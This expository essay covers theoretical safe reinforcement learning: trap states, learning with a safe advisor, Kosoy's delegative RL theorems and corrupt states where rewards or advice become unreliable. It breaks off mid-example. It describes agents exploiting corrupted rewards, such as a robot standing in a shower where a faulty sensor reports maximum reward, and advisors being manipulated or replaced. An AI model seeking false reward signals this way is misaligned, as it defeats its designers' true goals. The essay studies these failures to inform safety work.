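# Learning from an advisor who is assumed to avoid catastrophe: corrupt states, the cost of the assumption, and attempts to relax it

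## Why an agent that can make permanent mistakes needs an advisor

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by acting on its environment and collecting numerical rewards. Most of the field's mathematics concerns agents that try every option until they can tell which ones are good. This method works well for learning backgammon, but it is a terrible way to learn surgery because some surgical mistakes are permanent.

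One response is to give the agent an advisor, either a human or a policy that people already trust, who can take over a decision or show what they would do. (Many papers say "mentor" or "teacher" instead.) Several theorems now show that an agent with an advisor can learn to act well and avoid permanent mistakes with high probability, while asking for help less and less often. Most of these theorems assume that the advisor never makes a permanent mistake either. The proofs rely heavily on this assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with one hope people have for powerful AI, that it will prevent catastrophes humans could not prevent alone.

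### States, rewards and regret

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and a table of transition probabilities. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. On each step the agent sees the state, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives the reward there. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start and has to infer them from what happens.

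Rewards keep arriving without end, so adding them up takes some convention. The usual one is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1: a reward n steps away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, also multiplies the sum by 1 − γ, which gives the utility

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where rₙ is the reward on step n. An agent that receives 1 on every step then has utility exactly 1, and an agent that receives nothing has utility 0. The quantity α = 1 − γ is the discount rate, and 1/α is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about. With γ = 0.99 that is about a hundred steps; with γ = 0.9999 it is about ten thousand.

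Regret is the expected utility of a reference policy minus the expected utility of the agent, so the meaning of a claim about regret depends on the reference. Kosoy uses the optimal policy, which someone who already knew all the transition probabilities would follow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the advisor's own policy, which may not be optimal. With either reference, theorists say that the agent learns if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as the horizon gets longer. Total regret can keep growing, but it must grow more slowly than time, which is why it is called "sublinear regret". In the discounted version, regret must go to zero as γ approaches 1.

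A harmless example shows why this is usually a reasonable thing to ask for. Suppose an agent has two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One gives a reward of 1 at every press, and the other gives nothing. The agent tries one, sees the result, and from then on presses the button that gives the reward. At worst it wastes one step, which reduces its utility by 1 − γ, and this loss vanishes as the horizon grows.

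### Two environments that no algorithm can handle together

In Kosoy's example, a mistake is permanent. The agent begins in a state s₁ and receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state s₂, where every action gives reward 0 and it can never leave. The state s₂ is a trap because the agent can never recover the long-run value it lost by entering. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

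Any learning algorithm picks a on its first step with some probability p, which is the same in both environments because the agent has not yet observed anything that could tell them apart. In the first environment, the agent falls into the trap immediately with probability 1 − p. It then gets only the first step's reward, for a utility of 1 − γ when 1 was available, so its regret is at least (1 − p)γ. By the same reasoning, its regret in the mirrored environment is at least pγ. These bounds add up to γ, so at least one of them is γ/2 or more. An agent with a long horizon therefore loses, on average, at least about half of the available value in at least one of the two environments. Always choosing a gives a perfect result in the first environment and a nearly total loss in the second, while tossing a coin spreads the loss evenly between them.

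In this example, the agent learns exactly which environment it is in after a single step, but half the time that is too late to use the information. Longer horizons, which helped the agent with the two buttons, make the outcome worse here because the mistake affects more future steps.

The same arithmetic separates a trap from an ordinary mistake. A wasted press loses 1 − γ in utility, which goes to zero as γ approaches 1, while entering s₂ loses γ, which goes to one. An action is safe, in the sense these theorems require, if the utility lost by taking it goes to zero as the horizon grows.

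Caution does not solve the agent's problem. Suppose it had a third action that kept it in s₁ at a steady reward of one half. An agent that always took this action would never enter the trap, but it would lose half the available value in both environments, about as much as the coin toss loses, and it would learn nothing. Plaut and colleagues call their version of the example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They attribute the difficulty to the fact that an untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent can't ignore it, but might also lead to disaster, so the agent can't risk it.

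### Assuming that mistakes heal

No algorithm can succeed in every environment, so theorists have to exclude some environments from their theorems or measure success differently.

One approach is to assume that the environment has no traps. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so no experiment leaves it permanently stuck. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes two related conditions. An environment is recoverable if the best long-run result remains within reach after any finite run of wrong actions. It is value-stable if the agent can also recover quickly, in a number of steps that grows more slowly than the number of wrong actions it took. Under conditions like these, trying everything is a sound strategy. But many environments people care about don't satisfy them. The survey's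 example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. Some researchers soften the condition by restricting the agent to policies from which it can return to its starting state with a probability that the user chooses. García and Fernández find that, for this whole family of constraints, the threshold is hard to set sensibly and the constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

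The other common device is to divide time into episodes of fixed length and return the agent to its starting state at the beginning of each. An agent that takes the wrong action in the two-environment example then does badly in one episode and well in all the rest. This assumption is unobjectionable for a chess program, or for anything else that people can train in an accurate simulator, because the agent really can be reset.

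Another version of the episodic approach has no reset and instead changes the definition of regret, which makes its flaw harder to notice. It compares the agent in each episode with a reference policy that behaves just as the agent did in all earlier episodes and then behaves optimally in the current one. Suppose episodes last 100 steps and the agent enters the trap on its first step. In the first episode, it gets 99 units less reward than the reference policy. In every later episode, the reference policy also starts in the trap, where neither can get more than 0. The total measured regret therefore stays at 99, although the real loss grows by one unit on every step. As Plaut and colleagues point out, an agent that has landed in Hell counts as a success by this standard, since every action there is as good as every other.

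Agents with good episodic guarantees are careless about traps. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for low episodic regret over a sufficiently broad class of environments end up entering every trap they come across. These algorithms explore, often by taking a random action some fraction of the time, and an agent that does this for long enough will try everything.

So most guarantees in the field apply either where no mistake is fatal or where many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Kosoy names spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as tasks where neither holds, provided that no simulation captures enough of the physical world to train the agent beforehand. With a good enough simulator, the agent could make fatal mistakes in training and be reset. Plaut and colleagues doubt that controlled training can be enough for sufficiently general agents, which will eventually meet situations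 that their training didn't include.

### Bringing in knowledge from outside

In the two-environment example, the agent lacks information that it cannot safely collect for itself. García and Fernández point out more generally that an agent that explores by random trial has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad.

Kosoy argues that if a person can do a task, that person must already know how to avoid its traps, so it isn't a strong assumption that the knowledge exists. The hard part is getting it into the algorithm. Some work on safe learning builds it in from the start, assuming either that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic or that it begins with a completely safe policy. But much of what people know about staying out of trouble is intuitive, and few could state it as a formal specification. Recorded demonstrations help until the agent, exploring on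 its own, reaches a state that none of them covers.

The remaining option is for the agent to ask for advice as it acts. The usual reference for this idea is *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, though later papers tend to cite a 1997 technical report with the same title. In the "ask for help" setting, the agent can request advice on a step, and the advisor gives the action it would take in the agent's place. The agent performs that action, receives the reward, and updates its policy as if it had chosen the action itself.

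García and Fernández describe two strategies from this work for deciding when to ask. With uniform asking, the agent asks on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over the learning process. With uncertainty-based asking, it estimates how much long-run reward each action would bring (the Q-values) and asks when the highest and lowest estimates are close together. In the two-environment example, an agent that asks on one step in ten will most likely make its fatal first choice without help. An uncertainty-based agent that begins with equal estimates for a and b will ask straight away, and will stop asking once it has seen which action brings reward.

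Still, close Q-values are a poor sign of danger. The survey notes that in mazes the true values of the actions are nearly equal almost everywhere, because the squares connect so well that a wrong turn matters little, so the agent keeps asking when nothing is at stake. An agent's estimates can also be far apart but wrong. Later researchers based the request on novelty instead, so that the agent asks when its current state is too far from any state it has already visited safely. García and Fernández worked on such rules and concede that with a sharp cutoff the request may come too late.

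Some research has agents ask an advisor for help in order to learn faster, rather than to stay safe. Vandenhof's *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* develops a framework for doing this because agents otherwise take too many steps to learn an acceptable policy. Bad advice wastes some time in that setting, but it can do permanent harm when the agent relies on the advisor to avoid traps.

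Kosoy formalizes the "ask for help" setting by adding one special action, delegation, to the agent's ordinary actions. When the agent delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment just as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees both the advisor's action and the state that follows. Plaut and colleagues use a slight variant in which the advisor only shows an action and the agent itself acts. They also define success as the agent's average regret per step and its rate of asking both going to zero. Without the condition on asking, an agent could match its advisor by always asking.

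Delegating once solves the two-environment example. The agent sees the advisor take the rewarding action and repeats it forever, so its regret is zero in both environments.

### A judge instead of an advisor

The outside knowledge can also come from a judge, who never acts and only reads transcripts of what the agent saw and did. A catastrophe is an event so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. During training, the judge can label any transcript as catastrophic or acceptable, including transcripts of situations that never took place. Once the agent is working in the real world, it has no time to consult anyone, and one catastrophic transcript means that the whole attempt has failed. The quality of a learning method then depends on the probability of such a failure and the reward the agent earns if no failure occurs.

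With unlimited access to the judge, one could run the agent in every possible environment and, whenever a catastrophic transcript turned up, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. A competent learner would eventually stop producing such transcripts. Nobody can search all possible environments, so a practical version would train an adversary to invent situations in which the agent does something catastrophic. One would then have to hope that the adversary hadn't missed any such situation that occurs in the real world.

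The problem requires strong assumptions about the judge. It has a solution only if some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. No such policy would exist if the judge considered only outcomes, because an environment could always cause a disaster unrelated to the agent's choices. The judge must therefore evaluate decisions, and should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous choice in a situation it could fairly have been expected to handle. The judge must also be able to recognize such choices. A human may be able to do this for a weak system, but a more capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human. The judge would then need to be more competent than the agent, perhaps a person working with other AI systems.

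A judge who mislabels an invented transcript does no immediate harm. An advisor works in the real environment, so no faithful simulation is needed, but the advisor's mistakes can cause harm as soon as they are made.

If the advisor in the two environments picks the wrong action with probability δ, an agent that delegates on its first step has regret δγ, and later learning can't reduce it. The risk compounds if the agent has to delegate at many such choices. With δ at one per cent and a hundred delegations, the chance of never entering a trap is about 37 per cent. Kosoy's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the advisor takes only safe actions, so δ is exactly zero in every state. This leaves open how safe the advisor has to be if the agent's knowledge of what is safe comes from the advisor.

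## 2017: corrupt states, and an advisor who never enters them

An advisor who acts safely in every state is hard to find, because everyone becomes unreliable under some conditions. Someone could deceive the advisor, take the advisor's place at the keyboard, or tamper with the advice on its way to the agent. Reward signals can fail in similar ways. In 2017, theorists began to model these failures as corrupt states of the environment, in which the advisor's behaviour, the reward signal or both become unreliable. An agent can enter or avoid these states like any others. Under this model, the advisor has to act safely only outside corrupt states, but must never lead the agent into one.

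### Rewards that the agent should not believe

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied the reward signal alone. They add one component to the MDP, a corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward R(s), which is what the designers care about, and the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

A state is corrupt if C_s returns anything other than the true reward, and uncorrupt otherwise. The agent sees only the observed rewards, but its regret is calculated from the true ones.

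One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose cleaning the kitchen has a true reward of 0.9 and standing in the shower has a true reward of 0. The sensor reports 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so a robot that learns from it will end up standing in the shower. More data would help against random noise, but it will not help here because the sensor makes the same error every time. They ran a similar case on a small grid, with some goal squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 per step but a true reward of less than 0.01.

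A robot that knows its sensor might be wrong, but not how, still can't tell which readings to trust. Everitt and colleagues prove this by giving every environment a twin. A state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r in the twin, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. In the twin of the robot's house, the shower really is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen is worth only 0.1 and the kitchen reading is wrong.

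Since the robot observes the same things in both houses, it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the twin. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The most that any policy could collect in the twin is then t − m, and the robot's two regrets are

M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin.

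The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them is half of that or more, whatever the robot does. The arithmetic is the same as for the two environments with a trap, but there the agent learned which environment it was in after a single step, while here the robot never learns this.

This result allows for every conceivable kind of corruption, but Everitt and colleagues also consider a much easier case, in which the world has no traps, plenty of good states and a known limit on the number of corrupt ones. The agent tries to maximize true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it. It can still end up with nearly the maximum possible regret. Once it has visited every state, it will favor the one whose observed reward looks most promising, and in some environments that state is corrupt and its true reward is zero.

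### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it. If a robot's sensor fails in the shower, its only evidence about the shower's reward comes from that faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot might ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

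The paper's smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. Suppose that from both states it observes that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If either value were false, both states would have produced a wrong observation and both would be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible. It can therefore conclude that both values are correct. An ordinary agent observes each state's reward only while in that state, so it would have seen 0 once in the first and 1 once in the second. Either observation could be corrupt, so it could rule out only that both are wrong.

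More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can work out the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since a majority of those observations must be correct. Everitt and colleagues show that if this holds for every state and there are no traps, the agent's regret per step goes to zero.

Careful human evaluations can meet the condition if the agent receives them back in the laboratory, where its designers have prevented interference. Stories that convey human values might meet it too, because the agent can hear a story about any state from almost anywhere. Watching a person act is less dependable, because their actions in one state mostly give information about the states they could reach from it.

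Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent cannot learn what a person prefers by watching them. There are two states, and while the agent is in the second, it always sees the person take an action that suggests a preference for staying there. Either the person really does prefer the second state, or that state is corrupt and the agent is misreading an attempt to leave. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that thinks corruption is unlikely will stay in the second state forever, and if the state is corrupt, its regret is as large as possible. The first state is not corrupt, but watching the person there doesn't help, because they have no influence over whether the agent moves to the second.

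Delegation gives the person that influence. An advisor who controls the agent in the first state can decline to enter the second, and the agent can see this while its observations are still reliable. Delegation also avoids a danger in the proof for decoupled feedback, where the agent explores at random until it has collected all the observations it needs, including those from corrupt states. This exploration is acceptable only if the agent can leave the corrupt states it enters.

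### An advisor who is the only source of information about reward

In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the agent doesn't know how the environment works or what the rewards are, but its advisor knows both. The agent never observes a reward, so it can infer what is worth doing only from what the advisor does when the agent delegates.

The advisor need not always act optimally, but the advisor's most likely action must be an optimal one. Let L(a) be the utility lost by taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Kosoy requires that

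probability of a ≤ e^(−βL(a)) × probability of the advisor's most likely action

where β measures how rational the advisor is. As the loss grows, the permitted probability falls exponentially. The theorem also requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the agent's horizon in steps (roughly 1/α).

Kosoy illustrates this with three actions: one leads into a trap, one wastes a step and one earns a reward of 1. For a horizon of a million steps, t^(2/3) is 10,000, so we can set β to 10,000. Entering the trap loses almost all the utility, and the advisor may do it with a probability of at most about e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. Wasting a step loses only a millionth of the utility, so the advisor need only be about 1 per cent less likely to do this than to take the rewarding action. Such an advisor might waste nearly half its steps. The agent can do much better by delegating for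 a while, seeing which action the advisor takes most often, and taking that action from then on.

A reader asked Kosoy whether an advisor who takes every action with some probability is bound to fall into the trap eventually. She replied that the probability goes to zero as the horizon grows. An advisor who entered the trap at a fixed rate, however low, would violate her condition once the horizon was long enough.

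The theorem also covers corruption, which for Kosoy includes sabotage of the channel between the advisor and the agent, manipulation of the advisor, and replacement of the advisor by someone else. Her original version requires that these events be avoidable for much longer than the horizon with almost no loss of utility. It also requires the advisor to behave as though any corruption would cause the agent to act as badly as possible from then on. Kosoy considered the second requirement much too strong, because by the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to detect it and carry on without the advisor.

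She replaced this definition in a revision dated 30 November 2017. The revised version infers losses from the advisor's behaviour. If the advisor takes some action e^(−βL) times as often as the most likely one, the apparent loss of that action is L. The most likely action has an apparent loss of zero, and an action the advisor never takes has an infinite one. Kosoy requires that, for any policy the agent might follow, the apparent losses add up to at least the true losses, on average and with the usual discounting. She allows an error that vanishes as the horizon grows.

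Suppose the advisor behaves arbitrarily in corrupt states. A ruinous action there might have an apparent loss of zero, because a corrupted advisor would take it. But if the agent can reach such a state only through an action the advisor would never take, that earlier action has infinite apparent loss, which is more than enough to account for all the losses that follow. The advisor's refusal to take that action therefore gives the agent enough warning before it enters the corrupt state.

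The same reasoning applies to partial corruption. Suppose a corrupted advisor still has roughly the right preferences but understates every loss by up to δ. Over t steps this adds up to about δt, so the advisor's reluctance to enter the corrupt states must exceed the true loss from entering them by at least that much. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a β of 100 and a δ of 0.0001, the extra reluctance must be about 0.1. If the corrupting action is otherwise harmless, the advisor may then take it at most about once for every 22,000 times they take their most likely action. Worse corruption would require the advisor to take it less often.

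### Sane and locally sane advisors

In October 2017, between these two versions, Kosoy published *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which assumes much less about the advisor's judgement. The agent can observe its own rewards, so it no longer needs to infer what is good from the advisor's habits, and the best action need not be the advisor's favourite. In exchange, the theorem covers only environments that are finite MDPs.

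Her definitions sort mistakes by how quickly their cost shrinks as the horizon grows. Let Q(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When γ is close to 1, it has the expansion

Q(s, a) = Q⁰(s, a) + Q¹(s, a)(1 − γ) + ½Q²(s, a)(1 − γ)² + …

The set A⁰(s) contains the actions with the highest Q⁰. A¹(s) contains the actions in A⁰(s) with the highest Q¹, and A²(s) contains the actions in A¹(s) with the highest Q². An action outside A⁰, such as entering a trap, loses an amount of utility that does not shrink as the horizon grows. An action that only wastes a step loses an amount proportional to 1 − γ, so it is in A⁰ but not in A¹. An action that only delays collecting a reward by one step loses an amount proportional to (1 − γ)², so it is in A¹ but not in A².

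An advisor with policy π is sane, for some fixed ε greater than zero, if two conditions hold after every history h, where s is the current state:

1. Every action with π(a | h) > 0 is in A⁰(s).
2. Some action in A¹(s) has π(a | h) > ε.

The first condition forbids catastrophic actions entirely, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking one disqualifies the advisor. The second rules out an advisor who stays safe by never doing anything useful, but it demands very little competence, as Kosoy's word "merely" suggests. With ε at 0.01, an advisor who wastes 98 per cent of their steps and takes the best action on the other 2 per cent is still sane.

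A locally sane advisor has to meet such standards only in a set U of uncorrupt states, which must include the starting state. Whenever the current state s is in U, four conditions apply:

1. If π(a | h) > 0, then every state that can follow a is in U.
2. Every action with π(a | h) > 0 is in A⁰(s).
3. Some action in A¹(s) has π(a | h) > ε.
4. Some action in A²(s) leads to a state in U with probability 1.

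The first condition forbids the advisor from entering a corrupt state or taking any action that has a chance of leading to one. The second and third are the two conditions for sanity, now applied only in uncorrupt states. The fourth requires that the environment always offer the agent a way to do as well as possible without risking corruption, though the advisor need not be the one who finds it. None of these conditions applies in corrupt states, where the advisor can do anything.

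In the robot's house, a locally sane advisor could spend most of the day idle in the kitchen, as long as they did some cleaning. But they could never steer the robot into the shower, or even across a wet floor where it might slide in. Kosoy called this requirement unrealistic for humans and unsuitable for modelling an AI that is meant to prevent catastrophes.

### How the proof turns corruption into a trap

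Kosoy first proves her theorem for sane advisors and then extends it to locally sane ones. For the extension, she modifies the environment on paper. She deletes all the corrupt states and puts a single new state, ⊥, in their place. Transitions between uncorrupt states keep their old probabilities. The new rules for s in U are

- probability of moving from s to ⊥ under action a = the old probability of moving from s to any corrupt state under a
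- probability of moving from ⊥ to ⊥ = 1, whatever the action
- reward in ⊥ = 0

The modified environment replaces the corruption with one more trap. Once the robot enters the shower, it stays there forever and earns nothing, even if the real shower is easy to leave and the sensor fails only slightly there.

Kosoy then has to show that an advisor who was locally sane in the original environment is sane in the modified one. The first of the four local conditions means that the advisor never enters ⊥, and the other three establish the other requirements for sanity. The only difficulty is that sanity depends on the sets A⁰ and A¹, which might have changed when the corrupt states were removed. An action could count as optimal in the modified environment only because the better alternatives went through corrupt states.

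The fourth condition rules this out. In every uncorrupt state, the agent has an action in A² that keeps the state uncorrupt. Each such action loses at most order (1 − γ)³ in utility, so over the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that matter, the losses add up to at most order (1 − γ)². The best achievable utility in the modified environment therefore agrees with the original in its constant term and in the term proportional to 1 − γ, which are the only terms sanity depends on. This is why the condition is stated in terms of A², even though the advisor is never required to take an action from it.

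The theorem for sane advisors now gives an agent with low regret in the modified environment, and Kosoy then bounds the same agent's regret in the original. The agent does at least as well in the original, because corrupt states give a reward of 0 or more there and exactly 0 in the modified environment. The best achievable utility is also nearly the same in both. So the agent's regret in the original exceeds its regret in the modified environment by at most an amount of order 1 − γ, which goes to 0 as the horizon grows.

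In one step of the proof, Kosoy assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting state, since states that no policy could ever visit can be ignored. Michael Cohen objected that this might leave only ergodic environments, which have no traps. But the assumption still allows traps, because the agent can reach them from its starting state.

### Why the advisor must never go there, and why rewards must agree

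Suppose the advisor entered the shower on a small fraction δ of delegations. In the modified environment, this advisor would sometimes enter a trap, so it would not be sane and the theorem would no longer apply. In practice, delegating would itself sometimes take the agent into a state where it could trust neither the advisor nor the reward signal.

The assumption that the advisor never enters corrupt states also lets the agent tell them from good ones. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the shower. Under the first, the reward of 1 is real and going there is the only nearly optimal action, so a locally sane advisor goes there with probability greater than ε each time the agent delegates in the kitchen. If ε is 0.1, the chance of seeing the advisor stay away 50 times in a row is at most about half a per cent. Under the second, the shower is corrupt and the advisor never goes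 there, so a single visit proves that the shower is safe. If advisors sometimes entered corrupt states, a visit would not prove this. The agent would have to weigh how often it had seen one, and it could be corrupted while collecting that evidence.

The advisor's choices settle disagreements between hypotheses about which states are corrupt, but they don't always settle disagreements about reward in uncorrupt states. For example, suppose an agent can move freely between two rooms that are uncorrupt on both of its hypotheses. On one hypothesis the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0, and on the other the values are reversed. An advisor who picks a room by tossing a coin is sane on both hypotheses, because choosing the wrong room only wastes a step and the advisor chooses the right one half the time. If the hypotheses also predict the same observations, the agent can never learn which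 room is better, however often it delegates. Everitt and colleagues created the same problem with their twin environments.

Kosoy excludes such cases by assuming that if the agent's current state is uncorrupt under two hypotheses, both assign it the same reward. Their rewards can differ in any state that is corrupt under at least one of them. All the modified environments then have the same reward function, as the theorem for sane advisors requires, with a reward of 0 in ⊥ and the shared reward everywhere else. The agent in her earlier model did not need this assumption, because the advisor's most frequent action would have shown it which room was better.

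## How the delegating agent decides which actions are safe

The agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper predicts what its safe advisor might do, and acts alone when it is confident that the advisor could have taken the same action. It asks for advice less often than an agent that repeats only actions it has seen the advisor take in the same state, which would have to ask again in every new state.

### Hypotheses about the world and the advisor

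The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses and gives each a probability of 1/N. Each hypothesis specifies the environment's transition probabilities and the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. The agent knows the rewards, which are the same under every hypothesis. The theorem assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that, under each hypothesis, the advisor is sane for that hypothesis's environment.

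This pairing lets the agent learn about danger from the advisor's behaviour. For example, if a lever opens a trap under some hypothesis, the agent can rule out that hypothesis once it sees the advisor pull the lever.

For each hypothesis, the agent works out a plan, which is an optimal long-term policy made up of actions the advisor would take with probability greater than ε. It then divides time into intervals of T steps and repeats the following procedure.

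1. At the start of an interval, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and adopts its plan.
2. On each step, it looks up the action that the plan recommends and checks it against every hypothesis still on the list. The action passes if, under all of them, the advisor would take it with a probability above zero.
3. If the action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates.
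4. The agent observes the new state, along with the advisor's action if it delegated, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability is now below a threshold η, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

If the agent discards the hypothesis whose plan it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates if no action passes. The check uses only the agent's predictions about the advisor, so it doesn't take up the advisor's time.

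A single hypothesis can block an action until the agent discards it. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the lever opens a trap only under the third. If the threshold η is 0.01, the agent keeps the third hypothesis and delegates, but if η is 0.05, it discards that hypothesis and pulls the lever. The threshold therefore sets how large a risk the agent ignores. If the agent never ignored any risk, it would keep asking about possibilities it had almost ruled out and learn very little from each answer.

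*Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that no learning agent can be safe with certainty, since cosmic rays might flip the bits in its memory. In the comments, a reader asked Kosoy whether the AI takes an action only after it has seen the human do the same in that state. She answered that the agent generalizes from what it has observed, so the number of hypotheses matters rather than the number of states. She added that η should shrink as the horizon grows, which makes an agent with longer-term plans more cautious.

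Suppose an agent is in a building with a thousand rooms, each containing a red lever and a green one. If its only two hypotheses are that every red lever opens a trap and that every green lever does, it can delegate once, in the first room, and learn which colour is safe throughout the building. But if the dangerous colour can differ from room to room with no pattern, the agent needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses to cover the possibilities and has to delegate in every room.

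### The bounds on regret and delegation

A sane advisor never takes an action that loses long-run value, so delegated actions are safe. While the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's own actions are safe too, because it acts alone only when the real advisor might have done the same. The agent can therefore choose a fatal action only after it has discarded the true hypothesis. Each time it discards any hypotheses, the chance that the true one has fallen below the threshold is at most η. It can do this at most N − 1 times, so the total risk is at most η(N − 1).

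Kosoy bounds the regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times the sum of four terms. Let |A| be the number of actions and let κ measure how costly recoverable errors are, so that one such error loses about ακ in utility. The terms are

- ηN, for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis
- κ/T, for the disruption caused by changing plans at the start of each interval
- √(αT ln N / η), for following the plan of a false hypothesis
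- (αT ln N / η²)(1/ε + |A|), for the steps lost to delegation.

The third term stays small because mistakes that reduce reward are informative. If a plan based on a false hypothesis earns less reward than the best plan would, the rewards help to show that the hypothesis is false. If the plan earns just as much, following it does no harm.

The fourth term depends on how often the agent delegates, which Kosoy bounds with a similar argument. When the agent delegates because a recommended action has failed the check, it gives a probability of at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor takes this action more than ε of the time, and at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor choose helps to separate these hypotheses and yields information of order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is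 at most of order ln N / (ηε). With ten hypotheses, an ε of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, the precise formula gives at most about 1,200 delegations over the agent's infinite life. This count applies to an idealized agent that learns the true hypothesis whenever it is about to discard it. Kosoy analyses this agent first, then adds the ηN term to allow for the difference between it and the actual agent.

The choice of η and T involves a compromise. A lower threshold makes the agent less likely to discard the truth but more likely to delegate. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of plan, but the agent then spends more time on each bad one. If η shrinks in proportion to α^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to α^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate, and under every hypothesis the regret is less than

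C × (N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(κ + 1))^(1/4) × α^(1/4)

where C is a fixed constant that Kosoy does not calculate. The number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4), except with a probability that also vanishes as the horizon grows. Leaving out all the constants, a horizon of a million steps corresponds to a regret of about 0.03 and about 32 delegations. At a hundred million steps the regret is 0.01 with 100 delegations, so the agent asks for help on an ever smaller fraction of its steps. It has to know the horizon in advance, because η and T depend on it.

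The regret bound is not very sensitive to the advisor's competence. If ε becomes 16 times smaller, the bound on regret at most doubles, and the bound on the number of delegations grows at most eightfold. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Kosoy suggested that the advisor might not need to take optimal actions even occasionally, and that "good enough" actions could suffice if regret were measured against the best policy that uses only such actions.

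The number of hypotheses matters far more. Suppose C is 1, ε is 0.1, κ is 1 and there are two actions. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With two hypotheses, that requires a horizon longer than about 1,100 steps. With a hundred, it requires about 110 trillion. The agent may well do much better than this worst-case bound, and Kosoy expected that other bounds could depend on the number of states and actions instead of the number of hypotheses. Still, a realistic model of the world would need far more than a hundred hypotheses, so this theorem would guarantee almost nothing for it at any practical horizon.

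All these figures concern traps in environments without corrupt states. Kosoy's 2017 version has the same α^(1/4) rate and extends it to corrupt states, using the replacement trick that turns them into a trap. Kosoy left corruption out of the 2019 paper for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work. The announcement also overstates the corruption result. According to MIRI, the method ensures, under certain assumptions, that nobody will ever tamper with the agent's rewards or advice, and, as a special case, that the advisor cannot lead the agent into a corrupt state. But the theorem assumes that the advisor doesn't do this, and even then the agent may discard the true hypothesis and enter a corrupt state on its own.

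### Why the agent can't simply delegate forever

If the advisor is perfectly safe, an agent that always delegates will be too. But it will never do better than the advisor, and a sane advisor may still waste most of their steps.

In the earlier example with two harmless buttons, only one button gives a reward. An advisor who tosses a coin on every step to choose between them is sane for any ε below one half. But an agent that always delegates to this advisor gets half the available reward, so its regret stays at one half however long the horizon is. Kosoy makes this point with a version of the example that has any number of buttons.

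Her algorithm never delegates here. Under both hypotheses the advisor might press either button, so both buttons pass the check. The agent tries one, sees whether it gives a reward, and then knows which to press. It relies on the advisor to determine which actions are safe and learns from rewards which of those is best.

### An advisor who is wrong one time in a hundred

The algorithm also does well in the two environments with a trap, where one of the actions a and b earns 1 per step and the other is fatal. The two hypotheses, that a is safe and that b is safe, each have a probability of one half. Under either hypothesis, the advisor always takes the safe action.

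Suppose the first hypothesis is true. The plan recommends a if the agent picks the first hypothesis and b if it picks the second. Either action fails the check because the advisor would never take it under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. It then sees the advisor take a, which the second hypothesis had ruled out. Only the first hypothesis remains, so a passes the check on every later step and the agent's regret is zero.

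In this illustration, which is not a published result, the advisor carelessly takes the fatal action 1 per cent of the time, and the hypotheses account for this. Under the first hypothesis, the advisor takes a with probability 0.99 and b with probability 0.01. Under the second, these probabilities are reversed.

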